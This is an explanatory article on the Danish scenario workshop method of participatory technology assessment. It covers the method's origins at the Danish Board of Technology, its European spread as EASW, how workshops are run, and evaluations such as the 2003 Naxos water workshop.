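# Scenario workshops: a Danish method of participatory technology assessment and its use for AI

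## What is a scenario workshop, and where did it come from?

A scenario workshop is a meeting, usually two days long, where people with different stakes in a local problem criticise several prepared descriptions of possible futures, form their own vision and draft a plan of action. The participants belong to four role groups: citizens, policymakers, business representatives and experts. The Danish Board of Technology, then a public body that advised the Danish parliament, developed the method between 1991 and 1993 for a project on ecological towns. From 1994 the European Commission spread it abroad as the European Awareness Scenario Workshop, or EASW.

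The scenarios are pictures of the future. Each describes one possible way of solving the problem, and none is a prediction. *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (Andersen and Jæger, 2001) explains that participants draw on their own experience to point out what is good and bad in each scenario, and take from it whatever they want for a vision of their own. They do not choose the best scenario or guess which is most likely. Much of the record of the method's beginnings comes from articles by Ida-Elisabeth Andersen, who worked at the Board, and Birgit Jæger, who worked at Roskilde University, so a good part of that record comes from the institution that invented the method.

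### Technology assessment and the Danish Board of Technology

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform decisions about it. It does not test whether the technology works. The Danish Board of Technology studied what a technology offered and how it would affect people, the environment and social conditions, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a set of profiles from the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies. An assessment could simply set out the conflicts and options, without making a recommendation.

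Technology assessment becomes participatory when citizens or affected groups join experts in judging a technology. One argument for this is political. The Danish Board of Technology's *EUROPTA Project*, an account of a six-country comparison made in 1998–99, linked the growth of such methods to public doubts about new science and to uncertainty and inequality in modern society. The other argument, on which the scenario workshop relies heavily, is about knowledge. The Board counted users, consumers and lay people among its experts because they knew things that academics did not.

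Denmark set up the Board in 1986 as a temporary statutory body, and parliament re-established it as an independent public institution in 1995. According to EPTA, the Board was expected to spread knowledge about technology and its effects to better inform public debate, and to give parliament assessments and ideas for political action. It was also expected to build on the action research of the late 1970s and early 1980s, in which social scientists worked with the people they studied to change something. By the mid-1990s the workshop had become a characteristic part of the Danish approach, which Cronberg (1996), in *Technology Assessment in the Danish Socio-Political Context*, described as centred on public debate, social experiments and "dialogue/scenario workshops".

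Andersen and Jæger trace all this to an older tradition of public debate. Danish local authorities must by law hold public hearings on their plans for an area, and the country has had folk high schools for adults since the nineteenth century. They also say the movement against nuclear power helped bring about the Board's creation. Meyer's *Denmark* (2019), a history of nuclear energy and Danish society, describes what that movement achieved. In 1974 it persuaded the government to leave the nuclear decision to parliament and to pay for a public debate on energy. The government postponed licensing in 1976, and on 29 March 1985 parliament excluded nuclear power from future energy planning. Andersen and Jæger mention a referendum in 1984, but none of the three steps Meyer lists was a referendum.

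### Why engineers' advice was not enough

At the start of the 1990s, there was broad political agreement that Danish towns had to become ecologically sustainable, but it was much less clear what this meant for a given street. The change would affect the whole technical infrastructure for energy, water, wastewater and solid waste, as well as residents' daily lives, habits and values. For example, a household can save water by installing a programmable tap or by changing how its members wash. The choice determines who has to act and how they live afterwards. Engineers can compare taps, but they have no special knowledge of what residents will put up with.

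The project team therefore wanted things that technical advice could not supply. It wanted to know which visions people in actual towns already had and what stood in their way. It also wanted policy proposals that named who must do what, and a better-informed debate, which it thought necessary if any changes were to last. As Andersen and Jæger acknowledge, the team assumed that a meeting of people from different places and sectors would produce new ideas, and it based the design on this assumption before anyone had tested it.

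Andersen and Jæger connect the project with the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, but *Scenario Workshop Methodology*, a project entry at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), gives an earlier start date of 1 October 1991. The entry lists DTU's Morten Elle as a project manager and Andersen, Oluf Danielsen and Lise Drewes Nielsen among the participants. Elle wrote the scenarios and rewrote them many times as experts and others criticised the drafts, according to Wakamatsu (若松, 2009) in *DBT（デンマーク技術委員会）が用いる多様な参加型手法*, a survey of the Board's methods by a researcher who had a desk in its Copenhagen office for a year from the summer of 2000.

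The team ran workshops in four Danish communities in 1992, using four scenarios of family life in 2010. Wakamatsu gives the year as 1993, but Jæger and Andersen, who was there, give 1992. In January 1993 a public conference received the results, a report and a national plan for urban ecology. The Danish Ministry of the Environment later carried out part of the plan.

### How it differs from a consensus conference

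The Board had already been involving citizens through consensus conferences since 1987, a format that organisers took up in countries including Norway, Israel and South Korea. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko, 2025) describes the standard form, in which a panel of 12 to 16 citizens spends two weekends studying a disputed question about science or technology. A public conference follows, with stakeholders and policymakers as witnesses, and produces a consensus document for decision-makers and the public.

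That panel consists only of citizens, and everyone else is there to answer their questions. In a scenario workshop, citizens are one of four role groups. Officials, builders and engineers sit down with them and must also criticise, imagine and plan. Andersen and Jæger found that this tended to bring together people who lived in the same place but did not normally talk to each other.

The two methods also divide control of the agenda differently. In a consensus conference, the citizen panel sets the agenda (Andersen and Jæger, 1999, *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences*). In a scenario workshop, participants work out their own visions, but they start from scenarios that somebody else has written. Leif Gjesing Hansen, who helped run a workshop on freight transport in the Danish town of Kolding in November 1996, warns in *Transportsektorens territorielle forankring* that anyone who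 writes scenarios should be aware of setting an agenda for the discussion. Citizens in a scenario workshop thus give up some control over the questions, but in return they work directly with people who may be able to put the answers into practice.

A scenario workshop produces a common vision and a plan of action, whereas a consensus conference produces a statement of what the panel thinks. The Board therefore used them for different problems. It recommended consensus conferences for regulatory questions that need public support, where politicians have to find out people's attitudes. A scenario workshop starts with a problem that everyone already recognises and looks for solutions. Andersen and Jæger add that the subject must be something the participants can act on, and that the important decisions must still be open.

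### The future workshop and scenario planning

Much of the scenario workshop's structure comes from an older method, the future workshop. In a future workshop, about 15 to 25 people directly affected by a problem meet, often for a single day. They spend the morning criticising the present situation, the early afternoon imagining a better one, and the rest of the day turning that vision into actions. The scenario workshop keeps this order of criticism, vision and realisation. *Future Workshop*, by the British participation charity Involve, describes the scenario workshop as a more developed version of the future workshop, based on the same principles.

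The Board expanded the future workshop to include politicians, civil servants, firms and technical experts as well as residents. It also gave participants several scenarios to read beforehand, so in the first stage they criticise these possible futures instead of the world as it is.

The Board did not invent the future workshop, though Involve credits it with that method too. Hansen cites a Danish edition of Robert Jungk and Norbert Müllert's book on future workshops, *Fremtidsværksteder*, from 1984, two years before the Board existed. The Board borrowed the method and kept using it alongside the scenario workshop.

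The scenarios have a different origin. Scenario-building began in the military, and large companies such as Shell adapted it when they had to make long-term investments in fast-changing markets, according to worker-participation.eu, a website on employee participation in Europe. It then moved into public policy. The Mont Fleur scenarios of 1991, for instance, brought many parties together to consider South Africa after apartheid.

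It is uncertain how much of this the Danish team had in mind. Hansen describes the scenario workshop as combining scenario writing with a workshop process, and links it to futures research and strategic planning. But the planning books Hansen lists are those behind the Kolding workshop, and Elle may have read different ones in 1991. The Danish scenarios are still distinctive in that, as Wakamatsu observes, they have no plot. Each describes life at a single future date and is short and plain enough for anyone to read before a two-day meeting.

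### The European programme

The Commission department DG XIII took up the method through INNOVATION, its programme for spreading and exploiting research results. CORDIS, the Commission's research information service, reports in *European Awareness Scenario Workshops on "Sustainable urban living in the coming decades"* that DG XIII selected the Board's workshop for development across Europe. The pilot began in 1994 with an international workshop on sustainable urban living. Participants came from four cities, in the Netherlands, France, Greece and the United Kingdom, and each city then held its own workshop. Drawing on that experience, the Board and the Dutch research institute TNO slightly altered the method to suit different European cultures.

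In this first phase, the projects dealt only with the urban environment. CORDIS's *European Awareness Scenario Workshops* describes the Sustainable Cities Campaign, run by another Commission department, DG XI, as having made "a major contribution". The programme also helped others copy the method. It trained "National Monitors", who served as contacts in the member states, and put together a tested package for local workshops on urban ecology. Organisers could download software and run a workshop themselves.

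The ready-made package covered only one subject, so the Commission paid for a project called FLEXIMODO. Its aim, according to CORDIS's *FLEXIMODO*, was to make the method flexible in both subject and length. The project was to write and test new scenarios on urban mobility, local information provision and urban regeneration, with supporting material for each. At about the same time, a second generation of EASW projects moved into health, transport and information technology. Some European cities shortened the workshop to a day and a half or one day.

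The purpose of scenario workshops changed somewhat when the European Commission took up the Danish method. The Danish Board existed to bring dilemmas and conflicts into the open. The Commission also wanted public debate, and development that met the wishes of local communities, but according to CORDIS, in *Increasing Awareness of Innovation*, its wider programme also sought "to encourage favourable attitudes among the public in advance of technological innovation". That aim can conflict with open debate, because participants begin a scenario workshop by finding fault, and a sponsor who hopes for favourable attitudes may not welcome everything they find.

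It was also uncertain whether a Danish method would work elsewhere. Wakamatsu recalls a European scholar saying that the consensus conference was usable because it was in Denmark, where people are used to arguing. Organisers in other places still tried the scenario workshop. Eurocities, a network of large European cities, introduced it in 1998 as a tool for local discussion of a sustainable future. Wakamatsu's project held one in Japan in 2003 on the future of the Sanbanze tidal flats in Tokyo Bay. The Italian region of Emilia-Romagna includes the method in its guidance on public participation.

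It is hard to establish how many workshops the 1990s programme produced. Andersen and Jæger say only that they took place in "many countries". INPROFOOD, a later project funded under the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme, held 35 EASWs on food and health research in 13 countries, including Portugal, Slovakia and Turkey.

### From the Board to Democracy X

In 2012, Denmark abolished the Board, where the method began, and a private foundation of the same name took over its work. As background, EPTA describes a decade of hardening division between left and right in Danish politics. The two blocs talked to each other less and had less use for independent assessments, and demand for parliamentary hearings fell sharply. The foundation had to rely on outside funding from sources including municipalities, government agencies and European institutions, and it expected to work more often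 for decision-makers other than the Danish parliament.

It later merged with DeltagerDanmark ("ParticipationDenmark"), an organisation founded in 2016 that ran partnerships with Danish municipalities on climate and energy. In the Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations*, the partners announced a combined staff of 65 and planned to complete the merger in the first quarter of 2023. The merged foundation took the name Democracy X in 2024. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, it still specialises in participatory technology assessment and often works with Danish members of parliament, but since 2017 it has been an associate rather than a full member of the EPTA network.

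## How is a scenario workshop run?

Organisers do much of the work on a scenario workshop before anyone meets. They pick a topic, have scenarios written and recruit people for the four role groups. Participants then criticise the scenarios, develop visions and draw up a plan of action. The Danish urban ecology project of 1992 followed all these steps and held two rounds of meetings, while the later European version usually has one.

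### Choosing a topic

According to Andersen and Jæger, a suitable topic must matter to society, and people must already agree that somebody has to act locally. The topic should involve a choice between types of technology, and it shouldn't be too narrow. Participants must still be able to influence the outcome, and combining professional insight with users' experience must produce new knowledge.

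Urban ecology easily met these conditions, and the Board thought a later project on how public libraries should use information technology did too. But the conditions rule out many topics. A workshop on waste disposal comes too late if the town has already signed the contract for its new incinerator. Choosing between two brands of water meter is a job for an engineer. If residents still disagree about whether there is a problem, they are likely to spend the two days arguing about that.

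Andersen and Jæger add that a workshop works best when it has a "customer", a local, national or international body that needs the results and wants to use them. Finding one can be awkward because the organisers can't say in advance what the customer will get. Difu's *European Awareness Scenario Workshop* (2014), a short guide from the German Institute of Urban Affairs, recommends tying the event to a specific assignment or question so that the working groups have a real task.

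### Four ways of living in 2010

The Danish scenarios had to differ in their technology, their organisation and the social and political values behind them. The project team combined two axes to produce four scenarios. The first axis was who would act. Either the local authority or the market would start the change, and the authority, households or somebody in between could do the work. The second axis was how they would act, ranging from using technology to make the savings to having people change their habits.

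| | People change their habits | Technology provides the savings |
|---|---|---|
| **Public or collective initiative** | Low-rise high-density housing area | Block of flats |
| **Market or individual initiative** | People's solar house | Intelligent house |

Each scenario was a story of about two pages describing a day in the life of a family in 2010. The high-tech, individual scenario opens with Knud Hansen on his way home from work. Five minutes from home, he rings the kitchen to have the freezer pass a ready-made "eco-meal" to the microwave, and he turns on the heating. He often works at home in front of a screen, which can be lonely. The family drives to some of their many leisure activities, and they all go folk dancing on Wednesday evenings.

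Readers can have an opinion about a story like this without being engineers. One might like the heating but dislike the loneliness, and another might ask why such an ecological family still needs a car. A short analysis after each story gave simple measures of environmental sustainability, such as how much electricity each person used in a day, how much solid waste they recycled and how much grey water (lightly used water from baths and sinks) they reused. These let participants connect a way of life with the resources it consumed.

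All four scenarios met the targets for saving resources and avoiding pollution that Denmark had officially agreed for 2010, so participants were left to argue about who should be in charge, how far people should have to change their habits and what sort of life they wanted. If the block of flats had saved much less than the solar house, they could have settled the matter by comparing the figures, and anyone who disliked environmental policy could have backed the least demanding scenario. The disadvantage is that participants who thought the targets too weak or too expensive could say so, but none of the scenarios reflected their view.

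The axes also differ from those in ordinary scenario planning. In *Participatory Methods Toolkit*, a manual for practitioners, Slocum (2003) describes a procedure in which people score the forces affecting a problem for importance and uncertainty, then build scenarios around the two or three that are most important and uncertain. One of Slocum's example axes runs from a regional world to a global one. Both Danish axes were choices, whereas a town has to cope with globalisation without being able to choose it. Using choices as axes suits a meeting that has to decide what to do, but it gives participants no way to test how their plan would survive a shock. To test this, Slocum suggests adding "wild cards", which are unexpected but plausible events such as a flood or a political upheaval.

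### Finding the participants

The project team chose four communities of different sizes, all with some good experience of urban ecology. Participants therefore had something practical to talk about, but the project couldn't show how the method would work in a town with no interest in the subject.

Participedia's *Scenario Workshop* (2012), an entry in an online encyclopaedia of public participation, gives a typical size of 25 to 30 people and describes recruitment as very time-consuming. Organisers have to know who matters locally on the topic and may need to start several months ahead. Difu invites five people each from business, the city administration, politics and the public. This splits policymakers into two groups and leaves no separate group for experts, although Difu sometimes adds a fifth group to suit the project.

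Difu also advises organisers to recruit newcomers, for instance through a newspaper appeal, to join the people who are already active, and to include officials who don't normally deal with the subject. This seems sensible, since regular attendees have probably heard each other's arguments before.

### The two rounds of 1992

Everyone in the Danish project attended two workshops, each with 20–25 people. In the first round, people with the same role, such as citizens or officials, came together from all four towns and used the scenarios to develop visions. Officials could find out whether colleagues in other towns had met the same obstacles. According to Andersen and Jæger, these meetings gave participants and organisers new ideas and new knowledge about barriers to change. Citizens presumably also found it easier to work out what they wanted before they had to defend it in front of local politicians.

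Reports from these meetings went into the second round, in which each town held a workshop with all four roles present. Participants in each town split into theme groups according to their experience and interests. They had to agree on a common vision and write local action plans for energy, water and waste. If each town had five or six people per role, a meeting in either round would have had 20–25 people, which suggests that the project involved 80 to 100 people in eight meetings.

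### From criticism to a plan

A scenario workshop has the same three phases whether it has one round or two. In the criticism phase, participants can pick out parts of a scenario without accepting the rest. For example, somebody might want the intelligent house's heating controls in a low-rise estate run by the council. In the vision phase, they use what they have learned from this criticism to describe the future they want.

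In the realisation phase, participants work out how to achieve their vision. Theme groups draft proposals for action and look for financial, organisational, political or technical obstacles. Andersen and Jæger warn organisers not to overlook this stage. All the participants then discuss the proposals, clarify anything unclear and decide which should have priority. The final plan describes the chosen proposals in detail and assigns responsibility for each.

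It helps to have officials and businesspeople in the room when participants assign responsibility for parts of the plan. If the plan gives the water company a job, someone who knows the business can say at once that it is impossible, or that it would take three years. But naming an organisation in the plan doesn't fund the work, and participants can't commit an organisation unless it has authorised them to.

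The workshop alternates between small groups and plenary sessions, with set times for brainstorming, discussion, presentations and voting. The rules are meant to let everyone speak, ensure every idea is considered and keep the group working towards a plan.

After the 1992 workshops, the organisers evaluated the results, fed them into local political debate and used them in the national plan for urban ecology, the project's direct output. Andersen and Jæger admit that it is difficult to influence national policy from four local areas. Doing so takes a lot of time and money, and the organisers have to document the results in a form policymakers can use.

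### The European version

The European Awareness Scenario Workshop holds both rounds in a single meeting. In a two-day event, the role groups meet on the first day and the theme groups on the second.

*EASW*, a guide to the method by the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna, describes the sequence. A small group, mostly of specialists, first prepares scenarios on the same "who" and "how" axes and identifies the key people to invite. At the workshop, each role group develops a vision of life ten years ahead. All the participants then meet to compare these visions and pick out the most important themes. They form four theme groups, each with a mixture of roles, which brainstorm and negotiate until they have many ideas. Each group takes at most five ideas to the closing session, where all the participants vote for the five best.

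Participedia describes a slightly different way of narrowing down the ideas. After the role groups have presented their visions, everyone agrees on a common vision and derives four themes from it. In each theme group, every person states an idea in one sentence and then develops it, and the group votes on which three to present. Either way, participants drop most of the ideas. If four theme groups bring five ideas each, for example, participants reject fifteen of the twenty in the final vote.

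A single meeting is cheaper and takes less of busy people's time. But the officials in a role group then all come from the same town, so they can't consult colleagues from elsewhere. The organisers also have one night at most to write up the role groups' visions before the theme groups need them.

Difu shortens the event further, to the 24 hours from Friday noon to Saturday noon. Each of its mixed groups has one person from each side. These members speak partly as advocates for their side, but they must also weigh the other interests and reach a decision. The groups chair themselves, and experienced moderators stand by in case a group gets into trouble.

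### Who should write the scenarios?

The Danish project gave participants finished scenarios. This saved time at the meeting and made the four futures easy to compare, but it gave the scenario writers some control over the agenda. Participants could instead write the scenarios themselves.

INPROFOOD, the European project on food and health research that ran from 2011 to 2014, chose this alternative for its 35 workshops. Participants considered how Europe should decide which research to fund. INPROFOOD's *Stakeholder views, common methodology* explains that they described a worst case to avoid and a best case to aim for, then identified barriers and proposed steps for overcoming them. The organisers hoped that scenarios would keep people from falling back on existing solutions or old ideological quarrels.

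*The Danish Scenario Workshop Report* describes a one-day workshop held in Denmark in June 2003. Its 22 participants discussed how Science Shops, which arrange research for civil society organisations, could help citizens and universities work together. Five interest groups each wrote a positive and a negative scenario. The participants drew four themes from these scenarios and discussed them in groups that were as mixed as the uneven numbers allowed. They agreed to meet again in September to continue the discussion.

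Besides taking time, this approach gives participants little to debate, because a best case and a worst case differ mainly in that one is good and the other bad, and nobody will defend the worst case. The four Danish scenarios were all defensible, so participants had to think about what they would give up by preferring one feature to another. However, Slocum points out that people often find it easier to agree on what they don't want, which makes an undesirable future a useful starting point when consensus looks difficult.

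Participants can also build a full set of scenarios, but for this Slocum recommends at least three days for the workshop and six months for the whole project, including preparation and follow-up. Slocum's manual also describes starting from prepared scenarios as a common variation.

Organisers still have some influence when participants do the writing. Gemen, Breda and colleagues (2015) report in *Stakeholder engagement in food and health innovation research programming* that everyone at the INPROFOOD workshops received a briefing paper, which drew on the vision paper of an existing European research initiative.

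### Invitations or a lottery?

Organisers who choose the participants themselves can make sure that the important people are there, but outsiders may wonder why those people were chosen. INPROFOOD therefore tried two other methods. In one, organisers compiled databases of organisations from public sources and selected from them by lot. In the other, they published an open call and drew lots if too many people applied.

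The lottery was hard work, especially in large countries. INPROFOOD found personal invitations and follow-up calls almost essential. Open calls took much less effort, but without an expensive advertising campaign they risked attracting too few people. A random draw can also miss an organisation that everyone expects to see. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* reports that only 35 of the 39 planned workshops took place, because organisers in Belgium, France, Spain and the United Kingdom had to merge some for lack of participants.

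529 people from 490 organisations attended. The organisations included 116 business associations and 44 enterprises, but only 101 non-profit organisations without business ties, fewer than INPROFOOD had wanted. Gemen and colleagues report some imbalance at every event. INPROFOOD recommends considering help with travel costs for civil society groups that can't afford them.

The invitations went to organisations, which sent delegates, rather than to individual citizens. This is a substantial change from the Danish original, where residents had their own role group. PACITA, another European project, also worked with stakeholders, bringing more than 330 of them to scenario workshops on technology and ageing in ten countries in 2014, according to *Can technology fill the care gap* by Teknologirådet, the Norwegian technology assessment board.

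Selecting participants by lottery does not remove differences in power among them. INPROFOOD addressed these differences by running separate series of workshops for "large", "medium" and "small" organisations, so that a small local firm would not have to argue with a national industry association. The separation was incomplete because non-profit organisations were so hard to recruit that they could join any series. It probably also made the discussions fairer but less influential, because smaller organisations attended different workshops from those best able to change research funding.

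### Agreement or recorded disagreement?

Participants in the Danish town workshops had to agree on a common vision, and they voted to produce a short list of priorities. Such a list helps a council decide what to do next. But a vote doesn't record why the minority objected, and those objections may come up again when somebody tries to carry out the plan.

INPROFOOD did not insist on consensus and treated disagreements as important results. For instance, its participants generally agreed that more stakeholders should have a part in decisions about research, but they differed over who should be involved, how and how much. Knowing this is useful to a project that advises research funders, but it would be less helpful to a town that needs to divide up jobs.

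Organisers also need better notes to record disagreement than to record a vote. INPROFOOD's workshop reports relied on photographs, transcriptions and translations of the groups' flipcharts. The project's independent evaluator recommended audio recording or, failing that, dedicated note-takers, and warned organisers not to expect groups to report their own discussions fairly and completely. According to CORDIS, the evaluator also favoured two-day events so that participants could use the evening to summarise their position.

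INPROFOOD also kept careful records so that it could compare the workshops afterwards, and it gave every organiser the same toolkit for that purpose. Gemen and colleagues argue that when a wide variety of stakeholders independently reach similar conclusions, those conclusions deserve attention, even if the participants don't represent the population. The argument has some force, but separate groups can also produce similar results because they all concentrate on the same few fashionable themes, which Slocum describes as a "Zeitgeist" problem. The INPROFOOD groups had also read the same briefing paper, which may have made their conclusions more alike.

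## How well do scenario workshops work?

A scenario workshop might teach its participants something, get them to agree, or lead somebody to act differently afterwards. Each result needs its own kind of evidence. Participants can judge roughly whether they learned something in the two days. To check whether they agreed, an evaluator has to read their vision and see whether it settles a question they had disagreed about. Action may take years, and the evidence for it is in budgets and council minutes rather than in a questionnaire.

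The evidence is fairly encouraging on learning, poor on agreement over disputed questions, and thin on action.

### The Danish towns

All participants in the 1992 urban ecology project took part in an evaluation shortly after it ended. Andersen and Jæger report that the workshops were an important learning exercise and paved the way for better local dialogue. Nobody monitored long-term change in the four towns, so it is unclear whether contacts made at the workshops lasted or whether the towns used less water.

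All four towns already had experience of urban ecology, so dialogue there may have been improving anyway. People who had seen a local scheme work were also probably easier to interest in another.

There is a little more evidence of national influence. Andersen and Jæger say the results played an important role in Danish debate on sustainable housing and planning in the following years, and the environment ministry carried out part of the resulting plan. This is the best sign of action in the Danish record. But urban ecology already had broad political support, so the ministry might have done some of these things without the workshops. Andersen and Jæger say the major challenge is getting politicians to listen to the outcome.

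One way to study influence is to question people who did not take part. Joss (1998) did this for consensus conferences, the Board's other well-known method, in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. Joss sent a postal survey to members of the Danish parliament, interviewed some of them in depth, and used a representative opinion poll to find out whether the public had heard of the conferences. A similar study of the 1992 workshops would have questioned councillors and utility managers who had not attended. Their answers would have been better evidence of influence than those of participants who had just spent two workshops on the subject.

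### Water on Naxos

The most informative test of the method took place in 2003 on the Greek island of Naxos. It was part of ADVISOR, a European research project on the advantages and limits of different participatory methods. The background was the Water Framework Directive, a European Union law that makes public participation part of river basin planning. Hatzilacou, Kallis and colleagues (2007) describe the event in *Scenario workshops* and are unusually frank about what went wrong.

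The workshop brought together 36 policymakers, scientists, businesspeople and citizens from different parts of Naxos. The organisers had prepared four scenarios for 2020, each with a different way of developing the island's water supply. On the first day, participants worked in role groups and used the scenarios to imagine a sustainable future for the island and its water. In their vision statements, they favoured diversified development and "balanced water solutions".

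On the second day, mixed theme groups worked out what people would have to do to achieve the common vision. They came up with more than sixty ideas, and participants voted to select three. The outcome therefore depended heavily on how well participants could judge the ideas.

The workshop worked well as a conversation. It started a dialogue between groups with different interests and brought new people into the debate on water policy. Participants thought about the long term and raised ideas that were missing from the official debate. Hatzilacou and colleagues also found that participants learned from one another, though only "to a certain extent".

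The decisions were less satisfactory because participants had too little information for the vote. In a hypothetical choice between mending leaking pipes and building a desalination plant, a voter would want to know how much water each would supply, what it would cost, who would pay and how sure the engineers were of their figures. If nobody has worked this out beforehand, participants can't do it in two days of discussion.

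One expert also damaged trust among the participants. This risk is greater in a scenario workshop than in a consensus conference, because experts sit in the working groups instead of just answering citizens' questions. They can correct mistakes as they arise, but they can also put people off, and a facilitator has to notice this quickly.

The workshop also set aside a reservoir that islanders disagreed about. That may have kept the discussion friendly, but a water plan without the reservoir omits one of the decisions islanders most need to make. The workshop didn't create a partnership to carry out the winning ideas either.

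Hatzilacou and colleagues conclude that the method suits the preparatory stages of planning, when people need to get to know the subject and each other. They do not recommend it for producing agreements or action plans, even though its last phase consists of drafting an action plan. They also found it poorly suited to resolving conflicts or helping people decide when the science is complex and uncertain. Drafting a plan still has some use, because it forces people to ask who would do the work. But a council should treat the result as a list of proposals to investigate, without assuming that the island has agreed to them.

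### Two other ways to discuss water

ADVISOR tried other methods in other parts of southern Europe that also had conflicts over water. *Participatory Methods for Water Resources Planning* (Kallis, Videira and colleagues, 2006) compares the scenario workshop with mediated modelling and social multicriteria evaluation.

In mediated modelling, participants and a modeller build a simplified model of the problem together. They might trace how more tourism raises the demand for water, how pumping lowers the water table, and how scarcity then affects tourism. To build the model, participants have to state what they think causes what. Social multicriteria evaluation compares a set of alternatives on several measures, such as cost, environmental damage and employment, without converting them all into money. It also examines how different groups view each alternative, so a planner can see who would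 object to what.

| Method | Where it did well | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| **Scenario workshop** | Identifying goals and alternatives, educating participants, building their capacity to take part | Resolving long-standing conflicts, reaching consensus |
| **Mediated modelling** | The same early tasks | The same conflicts |
| **Social multicriteria evaluation** | Comparing alternatives, exposing trade-offs, bringing opposing views closer | Relied more on experts and gave participants less say over goals |

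The multicriteria method thus did better where the Naxos workshop had struggled. It gives participants better information about the alternatives, but experts usually define those alternatives and measure their effects, so participants have less control over what they are choosing between.

Kallis and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods. On Naxos, for example, organisers could have used a scenario workshop to find out what people wanted and which options they thought worth examining. Analysts could then have spent some months estimating the effects of those options, including the reservoir, before the participants met again to compare the options. This would have cost more, and some of the 36 participants would probably not have come back.

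The comparison is limited because each method had only one trial, in a different place with its own conflict, so a difference in results could come from the method, the place or the people running the event. The multicriteria team might also have failed to deal with the reservoir conflict on Naxos. Still, the results fit what each method asks people to do. A procedure built for comparing costs is likely to compare them better than a workshop where people spend two days imagining the future.

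### Objections to the method

One common complaint is that people can all agree on a shared vision only because it is vague. The Naxos vision is open to this criticism, since supporters and opponents of the reservoir could both support "balanced water solutions" and believe the phrase favoured their position.

People can also think they share a framework when they don't. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviews research that includes a close study of a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. The project's members interpreted their scenario axes in three contradictory ways. They never resolved this, and they published several works that treated the axes differently. This happened among professionals working together on a project, so it can also happen among 36 people who meet for a weekend.

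Defenders of broad visions usually argue that they are only a starting point and that the action plan makes them specific. This is right in principle, but at Naxos planning was the weaker stage. A better remedy is to ask participants to apply the vision to a known dispute and write down where they still disagree. INPROFOOD recorded disagreements in this way, and some later workshops on AI reject consensus as a goal.

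Others object to the influence of whoever writes the scenarios. Duckett, McKee and colleagues (2017), in *Scenario planning as communicative action*, examined this influence in their own workshops on managing livestock disease in Scotland. They judged the workshops against the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's "ideal speech situation", roughly a discussion in which people can question any claim and only the better argument prevails. One of their worries is that recommendations lose their context on the way to policymakers. By the time a minister reads that stakeholders favour a measure, people may have forgotten which materials the stakeholders received and which choices the researchers made in preparing them.

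According to some of the research the Agency reviews, scenarios built on two axes tend to exclude surprising or paradoxical developments, because these look inconsistent within the grid. For example, the scenarios might omit a future in which a town centralises its water supply but also leaves households to recycle their own water, though a real town could easily end up with both.

Supporters can reply that every meeting has to start from something, and that four contrasting scenarios leave people freer than one official plan. The new ideas at Naxos suggest that participants weren't confined to what officials were already discussing, although some of those ideas may have come from the scenarios. Organisers can also let outsiders criticise the draft scenarios, as the Danish team did, and publish the scenarios with the results so that readers can judge how much they influenced the discussion.

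The authority of scenario workshop participants is also open to question, because nobody elects them and an invited businessperson speaks for local business only in a loose sense. Duckett and colleagues argue that this matters more in public policy than in companies, where much of scenario planning developed. A firm can judge a strategy by whether it is useful, but a government that presents workshop results as the views of stakeholders also has to show that the process was legitimate.

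In *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning*, Andersen, Hansen and Selin (2021; not the Andersen and Hansen of the earlier Danish work) distinguish between inviting everyone with an interest in an issue and inviting those who can help a project succeed. The first approach is fairer, but the second is more likely to get something done. They also criticise the common definition of stakeholders as people who "own the problem", because it leaves out powerful actors who don't own the problem but could change a project's direction. For example, a regional finance official might not care about water on Naxos but could still block the funding.

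The best answer to this objection is that participants don't need a mandate if they only give advice and an elected council makes the decision. Joss took a similar view of consensus conferences, concluding that participation should support representative institutions' own assessment of technology rather than replace it. Organisers should then publish who attended, so that outsiders can at least work out what interests the participants had. But organisers who use this defence can't also present the action plan as a commitment by the community.

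Finally, people may talk openly at these events because little depends on what they say. A hotel owner will discuss saving water in 2020 more freely than at a meeting that is about to set next summer's water charges. The Danish project concerned a goal that most politicians already shared. Naxos did have a real conflict, but the workshop there set the reservoir aside. The cases in which dialogue went best therefore offer little guidance on what would happen in a bitter dispute.

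Low stakes can be useful, though, because people may need a chance to explore a problem before they have to defend a position on it. This is much of the case for holding a workshop early. Organisers could also raise the stakes gradually, for instance by getting the council to promise a written response to each proposal, but they would have to test whether the conversation stayed as open.

### Do other participatory scenarios have the same problems?

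Most of the wider research covers related but looser methods, which may lack prepared scenarios or the four role groups. It can show whether the difficulties at Naxos were specific to the island, but not how often the Danish format succeeds.

The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenario planning in government and business and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people often make about its benefits. Researchers from RAND, an American organisation, did the study behind the review. They were unlikely to be hostile to scenarios, since RAND helped to turn them into a formal method in the late 1950s.

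Learning is the best-supported benefit. In one study, participants in a scenario project rated their own skills in strategic conversation more highly afterwards. In another, managers and stakeholders of a Californian water agency attended workshops that used scenario-based decision aids. Afterwards, they understood the challenges of climate change better, and their views on how to respond had shifted. The Californian result is more interesting because a shift in views is harder to attribute to participants having enjoyed themselves, though it doesn't show that the agency managed its water differently.

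Only one study in the review measured how scenarios affected an organisation's performance. In that study, British water suppliers and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. But firms that are already doing well may have more time and money for scenario planning, and profit is a poor measure of a public meeting's value to a town.

The review's findings on policy are less favourable. It cites a series of workshops at which practitioners and policymakers looked back at foresight (the wider practice of studying possible futures to inform decisions) and found it of limited relevance to practical decisions. It also reports that managers may reject a scenario if it contains a threat they see no workable way to address. In public bodies, it is often unclear who the client is, because environmental problems cross departments. This lack of a clear client fits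 with Andersen and Jæger's advice to find a "customer" and helps explain why a workshop can end, as at Naxos, with no one responsible for the next step.

Another recurring doubt is whether participatory projects reach beyond the people who already hold power. Neuhoff, Simeone and Holst Laursen (2023), in *Forms of participatory futuring for urban sustainability*, reviewed 103 papers on efforts to imagine sustainable cities and found this unclear across the field. In 18 of the papers, the work involved experts from universities, government and industry, while the public sometimes received information but took no direct part. The review also warns of tokenism, in which a project looks inclusive but leaves the balance of power unchanged. Scenario workshops partly guard against this by giving citizens their own role group, but having a quarter of the seats doesn't guarantee them a matching share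 of influence over the town budget.

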